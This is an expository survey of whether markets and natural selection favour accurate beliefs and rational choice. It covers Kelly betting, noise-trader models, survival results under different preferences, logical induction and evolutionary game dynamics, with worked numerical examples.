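Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Only accuracy matters if all traders have the same discount factor, but otherwise a more patient trader can win with mistaken beliefs. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of ln 0.96 = −0.0408. The trader who believes 0.5 has an index of ln β − 0.0201, which is higher if β is above about 0.9795. If β is 0.99, the mistaken trader wins, and the price of A goes to 0.5 and stays wrong permanently. The mistaken trader also wins if β is 0.98, but more slowly. With logarithmic utility, a 100-to-1 lead then takes about 9,500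 periods.

The mechanism is saving. With logarithmic utility, a trader with a discount factor of 0.99 spends 1 per cent of wealth each period, while one with a discount factor of 0.96 spends 4 per cent. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, a firm owner likewise outgrew a more profitable rival by saving more.

Traders can also tie. In the market with a true chance of 0.6, beliefs of 0.5 and about 0.695 are equally wrong. If two equally patient traders hold them, neither vanishes. Each repeatedly comes to own nearly everything, and the price swings between the two beliefs forever. With four or more possible events, a trader who shares the highest index still vanishes if their beliefs lie strictly between those of the others, in a sense that Blume and Easley define using log-odds. The trader who vanishes may be the only one with correct beliefs, if the others are patient enough to tie with them.

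Prices may not match true probabilities even when the market passes wealth to the trader with accurate beliefs. If total income is lower after outcome B than after outcome A, traders will pay extra for a claim that pays after B, whatever they believe. Blume and Easley therefore assume constant total income when they discuss correct prices. Their survival result allows total income to vary within fixed bounds, but if income grows without limit or the market is incomplete, traders with false beliefs can win out over equally patient traders with accurate ones.

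Most of this work compares expected-utility maximizers with each other, so it doesn't show that markets favour them over other traders. In 2008, Scott Condie studied traders who instead consider a range of probabilities and judge each investment by the worst of them. Blume and Easley report that if total income is risky and the truth lies inside that range, such traders vanish when they compete with an expected-utility maximizer who has correct beliefs. If total income is certain, they can survive by holding a riskless portfolio and not trading, but then they don't affect prices.

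### Traders who learn

Real traders revise their beliefs. A Bayesian trader starts with a set of possible models, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule. Being Bayesian is a weak requirement. Blume and Easley show that for any sequence of forecasts, there are initial beliefs that would justify it. The important condition is that the trader's set of models includes the true one.

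If the set is finite and includes the truth, the Bayesian is safe. Suppose the Bayesian initially gives the truth a probability of 0.1. The Bayesian then gives any history at least a tenth of its true probability. If two Kelly bettors save at the same rate, the ratio of their wealth changes in proportion to the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. So a Bayesian who starts with the same wealth as a fully informed trader always has at least a tenth of that trader's wealth.

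Learning a number that could take any value is harder. Suppose there are three possible events, two of them equally likely. One Bayesian trader knows this and has to estimate only one probability, while another doesn't and has to estimate two. Both eventually learn the truth, yet Blume and Easley's result implies that the second trader's share of wealth goes to zero. After t periods, a trader's log wealth falls behind by about ½ · ln t for each extra quantity they have to estimate, so the ratio of the two traders' wealth grows roughly as the square root of t. After 10,000 periods it is on the order of 100 to 1. Prices become correct in any case, so this selection takes wealth from people whose beliefs are already almost perfect. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) discusses the 2006 paper, and the two are best read together for the exact theorems.

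*Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies a market in which Bayesians compete with algorithms that assume nothing about how events arise. These algorithms aim for low regret, which is their shortfall against the best fixed division of wealth in hindsight. The regret of a good algorithm grows only as fast as the logarithm of time, so its regret per period tends to zero, which computer scientists usually count as success. But to survive in the market, an agent must keep its total regret within a constant of every competitor's, and a logarithm eventually exceeds any constant. The algorithm's share of wealth tends to zero when it competes with a trader who knows the truth, or with a Bayesian whose finite set of models includes the truth.

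The order reverses if the Bayesian's set of models leaves out the truth, even narrowly. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 and the Bayesian considers only 0.5 and 0.61. The Bayesian settles on 0.61 and then loses 0.00021 a period relative to someone who knows the truth. The Bayesian will typically stay ahead of a good no-regret algorithm for about 20,000 periods. But the Bayesian's loss grows in proportion to time while the algorithm's grows logarithmically, so the Bayesian's share of wealth eventually goes to zero. Easley and colleagues find the same for a Bayesian who makes small random errors in weighing new evidence against old. Probably no one's list of models for a real stock market includes the exact truth, so the reversal seems more relevant than the earlier result, although both may take too long to matter.

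### A simulated market inside one reasoner

A bounded agent can be uncertain about something already settled, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, because it hasn't worked out the answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a simulated market to describe what a reasoner with limited computing power should believe.

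The reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language a probability, which serves as a price. If a sentence has a probability of 0.3, traders can buy or sell a share in it for 30 cents, and the share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each trader is a computer program that decides every day what to buy and sell, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

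Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so profits cannot depend only on proofs. The framework values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the process has proved so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a simple example in which, after a proof that P and Q are not both true, one share of each is worth at most a dollar in total.

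Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. A simple program could sell one share at a time, waiting for each digit before selling the next. It would collect 15 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore end up assigning such sentences probabilities of about 10 per cent, as long as no efficient method can predict the digits.

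Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can do this. For any single trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader", and each day sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. In Cootner's market, by contrast, prices improve because bad forecasters lose money to good ones. A real market is also only as good as its best trader. The simulated market avoids this weakness because its list eventually includes every trading strategy that a program can run in polynomial time.

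Many properties follow from this one criterion. In the limit, the probabilities are coherent, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0. Earlier, the reasoner learns patterns that an efficient program can express, often long before it could check the individual cases. For instance, if a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the reasoner comes to expect this without running the program each time. It also becomes well calibrated and learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones.

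Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it requires so much computation. Every day it has to account for more traders and find prices that none of them can exploit, and it uses its computing resources inefficiently. The guarantees hold either in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly, so they give little assurance about the reasoner's probabilities on any particular day. The algorithm also does not select which questions to work on, so an agent that needs one answer before it acts cannot direct the market's computation to that question.

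## The view that markets can keep or enrich traders with false beliefs

Noise traders are investors who trade on worthless information as though it gave them an edge. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from their proper level must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually stop affecting prices. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) modeled a market where noise traders can earn more than the well-informed investors who bet against them.

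Their market has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can swap a unit of the safe asset for a unit of goods, so its price is always 1. The other asset is in fixed supply, and its price depends on what people will pay. Each generation invests when young and sells to the next generation when old. Sophisticated investors forecast the second asset's price correctly, while noise traders misjudge it by an amount that varies randomly between generations.

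The only risk in holding the second asset is that the next generation of noise traders will be more pessimistic and pay less for it. This risk keeps sophisticated investors from buying heavily when the price is low. The price can therefore stay low, and the asset's holders then earn more than the safe return. This extra return exists only because noise traders are unpredictable. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the asset than sophisticated investors do and so collect more of the extra return.

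On average, a noise trader's return exceeds that of a sophisticated investor with the same wealth by

b − (1 + r)² · (b² + v) / (2amv),

where b is the noise traders' average overestimate of the price, v is its variance, m is their share of all investors, r is the dividend and a measures everyone's aversion to risk. The b at the start is the gain from holding more of the asset. The b² is a cost, because optimistic noise traders bid up the price they have to pay. The v in the numerator is the cost of bad timing, because noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying too. Suppose half of all investors are noise traders, with r = 0.25, v = 0.04 and a = 20:

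| Average overestimate | Holding more | Paying higher prices | Bad timing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.050 | −0.005 | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| 0.25 | +0.250 | −0.122 | −0.078 | +0.050 |
| 0.50 | +0.500 | −0.488 | −0.078 | −0.066 |

Moderately optimistic noise traders earn more than other traders. With them in the market, the asset sells for 0.48 on average, compared with 1 in a market without noise traders. The people who owned the asset when noise traders first arrived bore that loss, which is the source of later investors' extra returns.

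Traders who earn more on average may still not survive. Kelly's gambler who stakes everything on every bet has the highest expected fortune but almost certainly ends up with nothing. De Long and colleagues warn that the noise traders in their own model might likewise be poor "virtually for certain" even if their expected wealth is high. Blume and Easley add that the number of noise traders in this market is fixed by assumption, so the model does not address whether they survive.

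To get around this, De Long and colleagues let some new investors copy whichever strategy has recently earned more. In the example with an overestimate of 0.25, noise traders then tend to multiply if they start above 40 per cent of investors and to die out if they start below that. If the dividend is also risky, their expected share never shrinks to zero, however slowly investors switch strategies. But noise traders nearly disappear if new investors copy the strategy that gave its users more utility, a measure that penalizes risk. De Long and colleagues consider copying based on returns more realistic, because a pension fund choosing a manager tends to look at past returns and mistake risk-taking for skill. That seems plausible, but it explains only how a strategy attracts new users, not whether they get rich.

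### Errors that correct for caution

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are and do not affect prices. With some misjudgments of this kind, the probability that noise traders eventually hold a high share of all wealth is close to one, even though they take too much risk and consume more than other investors.

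Kelly's gambler, whose fortune grows fastest with 20 per cent of it staked on each bet, shows how this can happen. A stake of 20 per cent is the choice of someone with logarithmic utility, whose relative risk aversion is 1. Most people are probably more cautious. With a relative risk aversion of 5, an extra dollar is worth 32 times less to someone who is twice as rich, and gamblers of this kind would stake the following:

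| Believed chance of winning | Share staked | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 4.1% | 0.0073 |
| 0.80 | 13.8% | 0.0181 |
| 0.88 | 20% | 0.0201 |

The accurate gambler bets too little for his wealth to grow quickly. The others are equally cautious but overconfident, so they bet more and grow richer. After about 420 bets, the gambler who believes the probability is 0.8 will typically be a hundred times richer than the accurate one.

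The bookmaker's odds never change here, and Blume and Easley object to the 1991 paper on similar grounds. Its noise traders face prices that their trades don't affect, so they are not really trading with the accurate investors. If they were, prices would reflect their false beliefs more as they grew richer, and accurate investors might be able to profit from the mispricing.

### An optimist who takes over

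*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models a market in which prices respond to trading. Two traders each start with half of a stock that pays a single dividend on a distant final date. They trade with each other until that date and consume only then. News about the dividend arrives continuously, and the dividend's expected value grows at a constant rate. One trader knows this rate, and the other has a mistaken belief about it that never changes. Both have the same relative risk aversion, g.

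Let s be the volatility of the dividend, and suppose the mistaken trader overestimates its growth rate by s²h, so that h measures optimism. The logarithm of the ratio of the mistaken trader's final consumption to the accurate trader's then increases, for each extra year before the final date, by an average of

(s²h / 2g) · (2(g − 1) − h).

This is positive if h lies between 0 and 2(g − 1). With logarithmic utility, g is 1, the range is empty and the accurate trader always wins. But with g = 5, a volatility of 18 per cent and true growth of 12 per cent, the results are:

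| Growth the mistaken trader expects | Average change in log ratio per year | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.081 | Mistaken trader vanishes |
| 25% | +0.052 | Accurate trader vanishes |
| 38% | 0 | Both survive |
| 64% | −0.415 | Mistaken trader vanishes |

Someone who expects growth of 25 per cent is therefore wrong by a factor of two and still takes over the market. If the final date is 30 years away, this optimist has about a 97 per cent chance of finishing with more wealth than the accurate trader. The optimist's typical lead takes about 89 years to reach 100 to 1.

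This happens because the optimist thinks bad outcomes are unlikely and sells claims that pay off in them, which makes those claims cheap. The accurate trader is risk-averse and buys a lot of this insurance, giving up consumption if the dividend turns out well, as it usually does. A very strong optimist gives up too much consumption in ordinary outcomes to have more in extraordinarily good ones, which almost never occur.

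The complete-market theorem favours accuracy because the constant k is fixed and cannot offset the growing effect of false beliefs. In this market, however, k depends on T, the number of years until the final date. The optimist's error typically hurts the optimist by a factor of exp(½h²s²T), but equal starting wealth helps by a factor of exp((g − 1)hs²T). With g = 5 and h = 4, the exponents are 8s²T and 16s²T, so the optimist wins. "Long run" here means comparing markets with later and later final dates, not watching one market for longer.

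Blume and Easley's point about prices has merit. If prices did not respond to the mistaken trader, anyone with g = 5 who expected growth between 12 and about 142 per cent could invade a market of accurate traders and grow richer than those traders. When prices do respond, the upper limit falls to 38 per cent.

The accurate trader is also better off with the optimist in the market, despite ending up with a vanishing share of wealth. The accurate trader could always have refused to trade, so any trade must have been worth making. In the example, the accurate trader's final consumption grows by about 5 per cent for each year the final date is moved later, while total consumption grows by about 10 per cent. A falling share of wealth is therefore poor evidence that someone is choosing badly.

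### Moving prices with almost no money

Cootner's version of the market selection hypothesis assumes that traders who lose their wealth also lose their influence on prices. Kogan and colleagues show that losing this influence can take a surprisingly long time. In their example, both traders have logarithmic utility, so the one with mistaken beliefs is bound to lose their wealth eventually. The final dividend is 400 years away and grows at 12 per cent a year, but the mistaken trader expects it to shrink by 1 per cent a year.

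After 100 years this pessimist typically owns about one part in 180 billion of all wealth. Yet the stock's volatility is then about 90 per cent, whereas it would be 18 per cent if everyone shared either trader's beliefs. In the paper's approximation for distant final dates, the pessimist's effect on the stock lasts for a third of the time to the final date, or about 133 years here.

The pessimist has this much influence by betting on disasters. If the accurate trader would consume an amount C in some possible outcome, each dollar the pessimist spends on claims to that outcome raises their price by 1/C. The effect is a hundred times larger when C is 0.01 than when it is 1. Disasters, though unlikely, also matter a great deal to today's stock price because consumption is so valuable when it is scarce.

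A market with no payments for 400 years is an extreme case, but it shows that prices can be inaccurate even when accurate traders hold nearly all the money.

### When the economy keeps growing

The same group of economists went on to study traders who consume at every date and live forever. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, keep the market complete and give both traders the same time-separable utility. They find that a trader whose forecasts remain worse vanishes, and has no lasting effect on prices, if either of two conditions holds:

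- Total income stays between two fixed positive limits, as in the theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley.
- Relative risk aversion never exceeds some fixed limit, however rich people become.

A relative risk aversion of 5 at every level of wealth meets the second condition. The optimist who comes to dominate the market when everyone consumes only on the final date would therefore lose to the accurate trader if both also consumed before then.

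If neither condition holds, the outcome depends on how the effect of the traders' disagreement compares with that of their risk aversion. False beliefs still make the traders' marginal utilities diverge, but a more risk-averse trader's marginal utility changes more for a given proportional change in consumption. If risk aversion rises fast enough as the economy grows, even a huge gap in marginal utility corresponds to only a small gap in consumption.

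In the earlier example with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5, the mistaken trader's marginal utility is typically 100 times the accurate trader's after 229 periods. With logarithmic utility, the accurate trader then consumes 100 times as much. Suppose instead that each extra unit of consumption reduces marginal utility by the same percentage, so that a hundredfold gap in marginal utility always corresponds to a consumption gap of 4.6 units. If total income starts at 10 and grows by 2 per cent a period, it will be about 930 after 229 periods, and the accurate trader will consume 50.2 per cent of it and the mistaken trader 49.8 per cent. Their shares get closer to equal over time, although their beliefs differ as much as before.

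People with that kind of utility keep the same sum in risky investments however rich they become, which is implausible for real investors. But Kogan and colleagues' counterexamples don't require such extreme preferences. If relative risk aversion is (1 + c)ᵃ at consumption c, the mistaken trader survives in a steadily growing economy when a is above 0 and at most 1, and vanishes when a is 0 or less. Constant relative risk aversion, which economists often assume for convenience, is the boundary case, a = 0.

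Kogan and colleagues also construct an economy where the mistaken trader's share of consumption tends to zero but prices never become accurate. The share shrinks slowly and fluctuates, and the other trader is so risk-averse that small fluctuations in their own consumption change prices. This again requires risk aversion to increase without limit. The 2009 results are fairly favorable to the market selection hypothesis in complete markets, as long as people have time-separable utility.

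### When traders cannot bet on their disagreement

Real markets are incomplete, so an accurate trader cannot always bet against a false belief. Blume and Easley report that accurate traders in such markets may save too little to survive. If optimists push up the price of an asset, its future return falls, and an accurate trader who sees this may sensibly spend more now.

Suppose a market has only one asset. Optimists have bid up its price so far that it will return 2 per cent a year, though they expect 8 per cent. Both kinds of trader hold it and earn the same return, so their relative wealth depends only on how much they spend. Ignoring risk, a trader who discounts the future at a rate d and expects a return R spends a share of wealth equal to

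e·d + (1 − e)·R

each year. Here e is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily someone postpones consumption when saving pays better. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, they spend:

| Elasticity | Accurate trader spends | Optimist spends | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 6.5% | Accurate trader |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | Neither |
| 2 | 8% | 2% | Optimist |

With an elasticity of 2, the optimist becomes a hundred times richer than the accurate trader in about 77 years, even though the optimist's investments are no better. The accurate trader is right to save less, because a return of 2 per cent makes saving unattractive. A trader with logarithmic utility has an elasticity of 1 and saves the same share whatever the expected return. This fits Sandroni's observation, which Blume and Easley mention, that incomplete markets still favour accurate traders with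 logarithmic utility.

Traders with false beliefs don't always gain in incomplete markets, as the table shows. Economists do not yet understand well how the set of available assets affects selection. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, cites several models in which missing markets or collateral requirements allow traders with different beliefs to coexist indefinitely.

### Separating caution from saving

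Accurate traders can also fail in complete markets if their attitudes to risk and to saving are independent. With the time-separable utility of the earlier theorems, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is always 1 divided by relative risk aversion, so someone with a risk aversion of 10 must have an elasticity of 0.1. This link has no obvious psychological reason, and recursive (Epstein-Zin) preferences remove it.

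Jaroslav Borovička showed in a 2020 paper that the market selection hypothesis can then fail. The QuantEcon online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* sets out the argument. Two traders with the same preferences disagree about how fast total income grows, and trade a risky asset that is a claim to all of it. Whether a trader survives depends on what happens when that trader becomes so poor that prices reflect only the other's beliefs. If the poor trader's wealth then grows faster than the rich one's, the poor trader recovers.

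Let s be the volatility of total income. A trader with a belief distortion of w overestimates income growth by w·s, and d is the poor trader's distortion minus the rich trader's. With risk aversion g and elasticity e, the difference between their rates of wealth growth is the sum of three parts:

- Risk premium: (d/gs) · (gs² − ws), where w is the rich trader's distortion. This is the poor trader's extra holding of the risky asset times its average return above the riskless rate.
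- Volatility: −(d/g) · (s + d/2g). A more volatile portfolio compounds more slowly, as with the gambler who bets half a fortune each time.
- Saving: (e − 1) · (ds + d²/2g). A trader who expects better returns saves more if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

Let risk aversion be 10, elasticity 1 and volatility 0.02. One trader is accurate and the other is an optimist. The saving part is then zero, and the poor trader's advantage each year is:

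| Optimist's distortion | Poor trader | Risk premium | Volatility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Optimist | +0.200% | −0.025% | +0.175% |
| 0.1 | Accurate trader | −0.100% | +0.015% | −0.085% |
| 0.25 | Optimist | +0.500% | −0.081% | +0.419% |
| 0.25 | Accurate trader | +0.125% | +0.019% | +0.144% |

An optimist with a distortion of 0.1 overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points. When poor, this trader borrows to put 150 per cent of their wealth into the risky asset, earns more than the accurate trader and recovers. When rich, the optimist pushes the risk premium down from 0.4 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Because the premium is still positive, the accurate trader, who now holds only half as much of the asset, keeps falling behind, and the optimist takes over the market.

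If the distortion is 0.25, the optimist, once rich, bids the price up so far that the risky asset returns 0.1 per cent less than the riskless rate. The accurate trader sells it short and gains. Whichever trader becomes poor therefore tends to recover, and both survive. The price response that Blume and Easley described protects the accurate trader here only because the error is large enough to make the premium negative.

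With time-separable utility, the same formulas give the standard result again. If risk aversion stays at 10, the elasticity becomes 0.1. The poor optimist with a distortion of 0.1 then saves less, which subtracts 0.225 per cent a year and turns a gain of 0.175 per cent into a loss of 0.05 per cent. In general, the three parts combine with this utility so that only the accuracy of beliefs matters.

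A higher elasticity lets a poor optimist recover at lower levels of risk aversion. With a distortion of 0.25, QuantEcon finds that for the optimist to recover, risk aversion must be above 9.56 when the elasticity is 0.5, 3.05 when it is 1, and 1.45 when it is 1.5. Both traders can survive only if risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity. If risk aversion is smaller than that, which trader takes over may depend on luck. Pessimists can also survive, but over a much narrower range of preferences.

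Dindo reaches similar conclusions for markets with any number of traders, using what he calls effective beliefs. These are the probabilities that would lead a trader with logarithmic utility to make the same bets. Among Kelly's cautious gamblers, the one with accurate beliefs stakes 4.1 per cent, the same as a Kelly bettor who thinks the chance of winning is 0.52. The one who believes the chance is 0.8 bets like a Kelly bettor who thinks it is 0.57. The true chance is 0.6, so the second gambler has more accurate effective beliefs despite having less accurate actual beliefs.

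Dindo combines the accuracy of a trader's effective beliefs with an effective discount factor, which reflects how much the trader actually saves, into a more general survival index. With time-separable utility and equal preferences, a loss on one part of the index cancels any advantage the mistaken trader gains on the other. With recursive preferences, the two no longer cancel. The failures also persist when beliefs, attitudes to risk or the behaviour of total income change slightly, which makes them a more serious objection to the market selection hypothesis than the examples with ever-increasing risk aversion.

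### Slow selection and small differences in taste

These results describe where a market ends up, which may not matter if getting there takes thousands of years. QuantEcon simulates the standard case, with time-separable utility and a mistaken trader whose distortion is 0.1. The two traders start level, and the accurate one is certain to win eventually, but the mistaken one still has a 24 per cent chance of being ahead after 200 periods, 13 per cent after 500 and about 6 per cent after 1,000.

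Yan (2008) likewise found that selection is very slow in a growing economy where traders have constant relative risk aversion. Yan also found that small differences in preferences can reverse the outcome. If income grows at an average rate of n, the trader who wins is the one with the lowest value of

discount rate + g·n + ½w².

A less risk-averse trader has an advantage in a growing economy because, with time-separable utility, lower risk aversion means a higher elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which leads the trader to save more. Suppose that income grows by 2 per cent a year and both traders have the same discount rate. An accurate trader with a risk aversion of 2.3 scores 0.046 plus the discount rate. A mistaken trader with a risk aversion of 2 and a belief distortion of 0.1 scores 0.045 plus the discount rate, and wins because the lower score survives. Greater patience can also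 make up for error, so Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, include a correlation between beliefs and discount factors among the ways the market selection hypothesis can fail.

Selection is slow whether it favors accurate or mistaken traders. In this example, with the mistaken trader in control, the accurate one would take over 10,000 years to fall a hundredfold behind. Borovička's optimist with a distortion of 0.1 also needs thousands of years to take over. Over any period that matters to investors, the initial distribution of wealth and the beliefs of newcomers probably affect prices more than selection does. De Long and colleagues similarly suggested in 1990 that "a noise trader is born every minute", so the supply never runs out even if nobody copies them.

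Noise traders might also persist because they and more disciplined traders benefit from each other. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, uses the replicator dynamics to describe a market in which disciplined traders profit from careless traders' mistakes, while careless traders benefit from the more accurate prices that result from disciplined trading. Each group does best when it is rare. In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined traders have an advantage of 0.6 − 1.6x when their share of the market is x, so the mix settles at 37.5 per cent disciplined and 62.5 per cent careless from any mixed starting point. If the groups instead harm each other enough, the mix moves toward whichever group has the early lead. Zhang assumes these payoffs rather than deriving them from trading or prices, so the model shows that stable coexistence is possible but not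 that any real market works this way.

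## Whether natural selection favours rational choice

The replicator dynamics, which earlier described shares of wealth, come from biology. Suppose that each organism inherits a strategy from a single parent and meets others at random, and that its payoff is its birth rate minus its death rate. If n organisms play a strategy that pays U, their number grows at the rate nU. The whole population grows at the average payoff Ū, so the strategy's share x changes at the rate

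x · (U − Ū).

The average payoff cancels out when two strategies i and j are compared, so the logarithm of x(i)/x(j) changes at the rate U(i) − U(j). If i strictly dominates j and the number of strategies is finite, this difference never falls below some positive amount. The ratio then grows exponentially and j dies out, even if the rest of the population never reaches a stable state.

For example, suppose the payoffs from the pricing game between two bakeries are percentage growth rates, and the strategies are sharing food and grabbing it. Two sharers grow at 10 per cent a generation and two grabbers at 6 per cent. When a grabber meets a sharer, the grabber grows at 14 per cent and the sharer at 2 per cent. Grabbers always grow 4 percentage points faster than sharers, so they go from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 115 generations and to 99 per cent in about 230. As they spread,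 the population's growth rate falls from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, extended this result from the replicator dynamics to any process in which strategies with higher payoffs always grow at a higher percentage rate. Under a somewhat stronger condition, which the replicator dynamics meet, selection also removes a strategy that is strictly dominated only by a mixture of others.

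However, the payoffs must be measured in offspring. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, considers games in which the payoff is something like food. Suppose one strategy yields 1 unit of food in wet years and 9 in dry years, another yields the reverse, and a third yields 4.8 in both. An even mixture of the first two yields 5 every year, so it dominates the third. But if an organism's growth rate is the square root of its food, the first two strategies each have an average growth rate of 2 over a wet and a dry year, while the third averages 2.19 and takes over. The third strategy is not dominated when payoffs are measured in offspring. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, prove that a condition called convex monotonicity is sufficient and essentially necessary for eliminating every strictly dominated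 pure strategy. In Viossat's example, this condition requires that extra food never bring diminishing returns.

The link with Nash equilibrium is looser. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator dynamics, meaning a mix of strategies that stays the same. A population in which everyone does the same thing is also a rest point, even when it is not a Nash equilibrium, because an absent strategy cannot grow from nothing. A population of sharers, for example, stays the same until the first grabber arrives. If a population stays close to a rest point after every small disturbance, that point is a Nash equilibrium. A population that starts with all strategies present and settles down also ends at a Nash equilibrium, but it may not settle. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, cite proofs that no reasonable evolutionary process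 reaches Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Booms and busts between generations

The replicator dynamics treat growth as continuous. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, instead let each generation replace the last, and found that a strategy that is never the best reply to anything can survive. Their game adds a fourth strategy, D, to rock-paper-scissors:

| Offspring of | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against D |
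|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| Paper | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

An even mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns 1.117 against any of the three and 0.1 against D, so it always earns more than D. In continuous time D would die out. But suppose generations are discrete, and almost everyone plays rock or paper, in equal numbers. Rock then leaves 0.5 offspring, paper 1.675 and scissors 1.175. The average of these is 1.117, but numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so long-run growth depends on their geometric mean, which is only 0.995. D leaves 1.1, which is more than both the geometric mean and the population average of 1.0875.

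The swings between rock, paper and scissors get wider over time. When one of the three is very common, the strategy that beats it is rare and barely raises the average payoff, so D does better than average and recovers. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that D survives unless the other three start in exactly equal numbers.

D does die out if organisms can inherit mixed strategies. An organism that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often earns a steady 1.117 against any mix of the three, so it avoids the booms and busts. Smaller changes from one generation to the next also remove the problem, as Viossat explains, because the logarithm of a payoff is nearly a straight line over a short range. In this game, giving every organism 30 extra offspring, regardless of how it plays, makes the changes small enough. The example therefore matters most for organisms whose numbers change a lot between generations.

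Dekel and Scotchmer's other example is harder to dismiss. Some organisms always play D, and others, called optimizers, make the best reply to the previous generation. If each type is half the population, both leave 0.55 offspring, and the mix returns to half and half after any disturbance. Shorter generations don't change this. But the optimizers forecast badly. They all make the same move at once, so they tie with each other. An optimizer that anticipated this would get 2.35 from each such meeting instead of 1.

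### Strategies that spread without copying

With genetic inheritance, a strategy gains new users in proportion to those it already has. People who imitate each other spread strategies in much the same way, but people can also try something that nobody around them is doing. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that this is enough to let dominated strategies survive. Their theorem covers every process with four properties:

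- Small changes in payoffs or in the population never cause a jump in how people switch.
- Unless the population is at rest, growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated.
- The population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- If the population is not at an equilibrium and a best reply is unused, some people start using it.

For every such process, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. A simple version uses rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Under many of these processes, the population then cycles without settling. Now add an identical twin of scissors. Under pure imitation, the ratio of scissors to twin never changes, so even a tiny handicap would tip it steadily against the twin. But people who try strategies directly are as likely to pick the twin as scissors, however few use it,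 while users of the two leave at the same rate per head. If k is that rate, and x and y are the shares of scissors and twin, then

the rate of change of (x − y) = −k · (x − y),

and the shares become equal. Lowering the twin's payoff by a small amount d makes it a dominated strategy, but this only shifts the balance slightly. Each time paper becomes common, the twin pays almost as well as scissors and much better than paper, so people switch to both.

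When people compare a strategy's payoff with their own (the Smith dynamic), the dominated twin repeatedly reaches at least 10 per cent of the population for handicaps d up to 0.31, and at least 1 per cent for d up to 0.66. These handicaps are large in a game with payoffs between −2 and 1. If people compare payoffs with the population average instead, the limits are 0.14 and 0.22. In a similar game, a dominated twin survives even when imitation has 90 per cent of the weight and direct comparison has only 10 per cent.

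This result depends on cycling. If the population settled, payoffs would stop changing and people would keep leaving the twin for something better. People who always switched to the exact best reply would also avoid the twin, but Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that this takes extremely accurate information. They suggest that people in large, complicated games may not notice that a strategy is dominated, but they don't expect anyone to play one knowingly.

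*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) traces these results to an advantage for rare strategies, and finds that dominated strategies can also survive when imitation favours either rare or common ones. Imitation favours rare strategies if, for example, someone asks several people what they do and considers each different answer once, however many people gave it. The elimination theorem therefore seems more likely to hold for strategies inherited genetically than for customs learned by imitation.

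### Risks that strike everyone at once

Even when the best-growing type takes over, it may not be the type with the highest expected number of offspring. In Brennan and Lo's *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), organisms make one choice in their lives, reproduce and die. Suppose the right choice yields 3 offspring and the wrong one 0, and that in each generation option A is right for everyone with probability 0.75 and option B is right otherwise. Offspring inherit their parent's probability of choosing A, which is f. In a large population, a type's long-run growth per generation is

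3 · f^0.75 · (1 − f)^0.25.

| Chance of choosing A | Expected offspring | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.50-fold |
| 75% | 1.875 | 1.71-fold |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.56-fold |
| 99% | 2.235 | 0.94-fold |
| 100% | 2.25 | extinction |

After ten generations, the type that always chooses A has an expected 3,325 descendants per founder but a 94 per cent chance of having none. The type that chooses A 75 per cent of the time typically has about 213. It wins for the same reason a Kelly bettor does. Its behaviour is called probability matching, and Brennan and Lo cite reports of it in people guessing flips of a biased coin, and in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

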